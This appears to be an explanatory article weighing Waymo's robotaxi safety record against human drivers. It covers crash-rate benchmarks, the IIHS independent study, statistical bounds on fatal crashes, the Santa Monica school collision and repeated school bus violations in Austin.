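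Waymo's record so far looks more like the second pattern. According to Axios, the company believed its November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, yet the violations continued. Its cars also entered closed freeway lanes again after the June 2026 remedy. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes bad habits hard to remove. That doesn't explain the original school bus fault well, since Waymo traced it to a conflict between two priorities, and a remote agent's mistake caused at least one of the later violations. Failures can also recur after a good fix. If a fix covers 90% of the possible layouts, a failure that used to happen every ten days still happens every hundred days.

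A company could test its own fixes more directly. After training the software on one set of cone layouts, it could test it on 20 others left out of the training and chosen by people who had not worked on the fix. If the cars handled nearly all of them, the fix would have covered that kind of event and not just the layouts used in training.

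## What the safety record measures

Outsiders can't test a company's fixes, so they judge robotaxis mainly by how often they crash. Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. The rate of crashes that injured a pedestrian was 93% lower.

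### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require the company to file. The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, divided by official estimates of the miles people drove there. Waymo leaves out freeways, then makes two adjustments that both raise the human rate.

One correction accounts for injury crashes that the police never hear about, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. Dividing the recorded number by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true number. Without this correction, the rate for human drivers would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

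The other is for place. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their work. If $b_a$ is the human crash rate in area $a$, and $w_a$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

$$B=\sum_a w_a b_a$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, its human benchmark is 5 crashes per million miles. If people drive only 30% of their miles downtown, the unadjusted city average is 2.5. A robotaxi with 2 crashes per million miles is 60% below the benchmark but only 20% below the city average. The adjustment is reasonable, but in this example it triples the robotaxi's advantage. Waymo can't also adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

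### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They adjusted Waymo's crash count rather than the human one. They read the description of each Waymo crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 crashes.

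By this method, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 60% to 75%. It had 81% fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for dense districts, so their human injury rate for the San Francisco area is 1.27 per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Two such different methods give nearly the same percentage, which is reassuring. Even a deliberately harsh comparison that mixes the two, using Waymo's own count of 0.67 and the overall IIHS human rate of 1.49, puts Waymo's rate about 55% lower.

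The study's estimates are less certain for groups with fewer crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that estimate is based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 269% above it. Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. Waymo's newer and larger data show big reductions in injury crashes, both with cyclists and in Austin.

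Waymo's staff have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a study covering 56.7 million miles, and the current figures extend that work. The IIHS team has submitted its study to a journal. The team is independent of Waymo but relied on the company for mileage and crash descriptions, many of which were partly redacted. Nobody can do a similar study of Waymo's US rivals, because they don't publish enough mileage data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its mileage, and that Waymo supports more robust reporting.

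### Objections to the comparison

Many robotaxis have nobody inside to be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied ones. So the injury figures make Waymo look somewhat safer than it is. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down 82%, so empty cars can't explain much of that drop.

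The human average also includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Streetsblog NYC (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unpleasant concept. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its service on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive. Its work with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the objection by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than that group.

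The totals also pool every software release, so they are weak evidence of how the newest one handles unfamiliar situations. They measure the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars, rather than the software alone.

### Fatal crashes and the rule of three

Deaths are rare enough that even a clean record proves little. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is therefore

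$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three: after $n$ miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied, which gives an upper bound on the fatal crash rate of 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human one. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

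| Claim about fatal crashes | Miles needed without one | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| No more frequent than for humans | 136 million | 8 months |
| At least 50% less frequent | 272 million | 16 months |
| At least 80% less frequent | 680 million | 3.3 years |
| At least 95% less frequent | 2.7 billion | 13 years |

These distances are minimums because they assume no fatal crashes. A single fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, raises the first distance from 136 million miles to about 215 million. A fleet that was 80% better would average three fatal crashes in 680 million miles, so it would almost certainly have one before it had driven far enough to demonstrate that improvement with a clean record.

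Waymo doesn't publish a separate fatal crash rate for its 271 million miles, because it considers the distance too short to show a significant difference. The evidence is much stronger for all crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo had three of these where the benchmark predicts 58, a 95% reduction, and given those counts the true reduction is very unlikely to be below about 85%.

### The child in Santa Monica

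At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned into the next street with nobody aboard. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went quickly between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo's path. The car, which was travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her near its right headlight, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Her injuries were minor.

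Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the collision as evidence of the car's safety benefit. The car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14.

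The model, NIEON (non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), estimates when such a driver would react to a threat. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that the estimate leaves out how cautiously the driver should have been going before the child came into view. A child stepping out between cars is to be expected outside a school in the morning. He also pointed out to Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

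Waymo's own numbers show how much the approach speed matters. A car that brakes steadily at rate $a$ over a distance $d$ hits at a speed given by

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2=v_0^2-2ad$$

For the Waymo, $2ad$ was at least $17^2-6^2=253$, so the same braking from any speed below about 15.9 miles per hour would have stopped it before it reached the girl. For the human in Waymo's model, who brakes later, $2ad$ is $17^2-14^2=93$, and the corresponding speed is about 9.6 miles per hour. Both figures are conservative, because a slower car also travels less distance before its brakes take effect. A human with ordinary reactions passing the queue at 9 miles per hour would therefore have avoided the girl, whom the robotaxi hit despite its faster reactions.

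It is harder to say whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. That is possible, though the NTSB hasn't given the car's speed inside the zone, and it may have been accelerating out of the turn. Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, arguing that Waymos keep to the limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the child more. He and Koopman can both be right, if the car did better than the average parent late for work but worse than a careful one would have.

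The official investigations are about caution. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the hour, the school and the children nearby. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB's later account, based on video, describes a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB has not determined a cause, and both investigations were still open in late November, according to Claims Journal.

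Waymo has since developed a model better suited to the question. Its Reference Driver, which Waymo (2026) announced in June with Delft University of Technology, can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. But *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), the research behind it, simulated a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that strays into the driver's path and a car that fails to yield at a junction. None of these scenarios involves a pedestrian or a school at drop-off time.

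### What a crash rate leaves out

The Santa Monica collision appears in the crash data, but most of the failures in earlier sections don't. Waymo reported no collisions when its cars entered the closed freeway lanes, so those incidents aren't in its crash count. Its comparison would have excluded them anyway because it covers only surface streets. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that such delays rarely show up in the data Waymo must report.

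Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match police records. If a stalled robotaxi makes a van swerve into a lamp post, the comparison omits it. (If the van hits the robotaxi, it counts.)

| Event | What regulators collect | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | Federal crash reports | Police records and mileage |
| Passing a stopped school bus | Incidents that surface in an investigation | Counts of violations, but not of correct stops |
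| Ignoring an officer's directions | Police notices in California since July 2026; recall reports | Tickets, but not the number of directions given |
| Stalling in traffic | Reports to California's regulator, which Waymo treats as confidential | Outside police crash records |
| Delaying an ambulance, or abandoning a trip | Nothing in federal crash reports unless there is a crash | Outside police crash records |

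### Counting passed school buses

Illegal passing of school buses comes closest to having a human baseline, because people have counted violations for years. *School Buses Are Back*, from Washington state's education office, reports that 101,334 bus drivers recorded 56,024 illegal passes in a one-day survey in 2026, or about one per bus every two days. Austin's cameras record about 7,000 a year, or about one per bus every 13 school days. Roads, fines and counting methods all differ from place to place. Austin's bus drivers hadn't reported the illegal passes by Waymos, and the district found them only by reviewing its video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

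Harris (2026) tried to compare Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in Austin. The city had just over 100 Waymos, which committed 25 school bus violations, or about one for every four cars. The area's 2.1 million other vehicles had one violation for every 263 vehicles. Waymo's rate per vehicle was therefore about 65 times as high, but robotaxis are on the road all day. Waymo's cars average roughly 69,000 miles a year, and if a private car does 12,000, Waymo's rate per mile is about 11 times as high. Koopman suggests a similar, tenfold gap in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The real gap may be smaller still, since many of the 2.1 million other vehicles seldom go near an Austin school bus.

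Harris adds that only 1% of ticketed human drivers reoffend, while Waymo repeated the offence 24 times. It's fair to treat a fleet with shared software as one driver who had been warned. But the fleet drives farther in a week than a private motorist does in a decade, so it has correspondingly more chances to offend.

The record lacks the number of correct stops for school buses. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, wants that number collected for human drivers too, according to School Transportation News. Waymo could probably extract its own count from its driving logs. By the rule of three, 3,000 correct stops in a row would show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one bus in 1,000. Waymo claims its cars are better than humans around school buses, and Koopman claims the opposite. Neither claim is secure until somebody publishes such a rate, though the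 rough figures favour Koopman.

Other social situations could be measured in the same way, by the share of officers' directions that a car obeys or the minutes of delay per encounter with a fire engine. These rates have to be calculated per encounter rather than per mile, because a million miles may include thousands of pedestrians but only a handful of police officers directing traffic.

### Better on average, worse at the bus stop

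A robotaxi can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be much worse in rare situations. If 1% of human injury crashes happen in unusual social situations, a robotaxi that had ten times as many injury crashes as people in those situations could still match Waymo's overall 82% reduction by having 92% fewer everywhere else.

Waymo's safety gains come largely from ordinary traffic. Nearly half of the 841 avoided injury crashes are collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo had 15 of these, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. Sobriety and constant attention help prevent such collisions, but they don't help a car work out whether a bus has finished loading.

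Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video". Koopman thinks the public will apply the standard "better than a human driver" to each crash. Adkins is right about how to decide whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's school district has urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. Fewer collisions at junctions across town don't make that precaution unnecessary.
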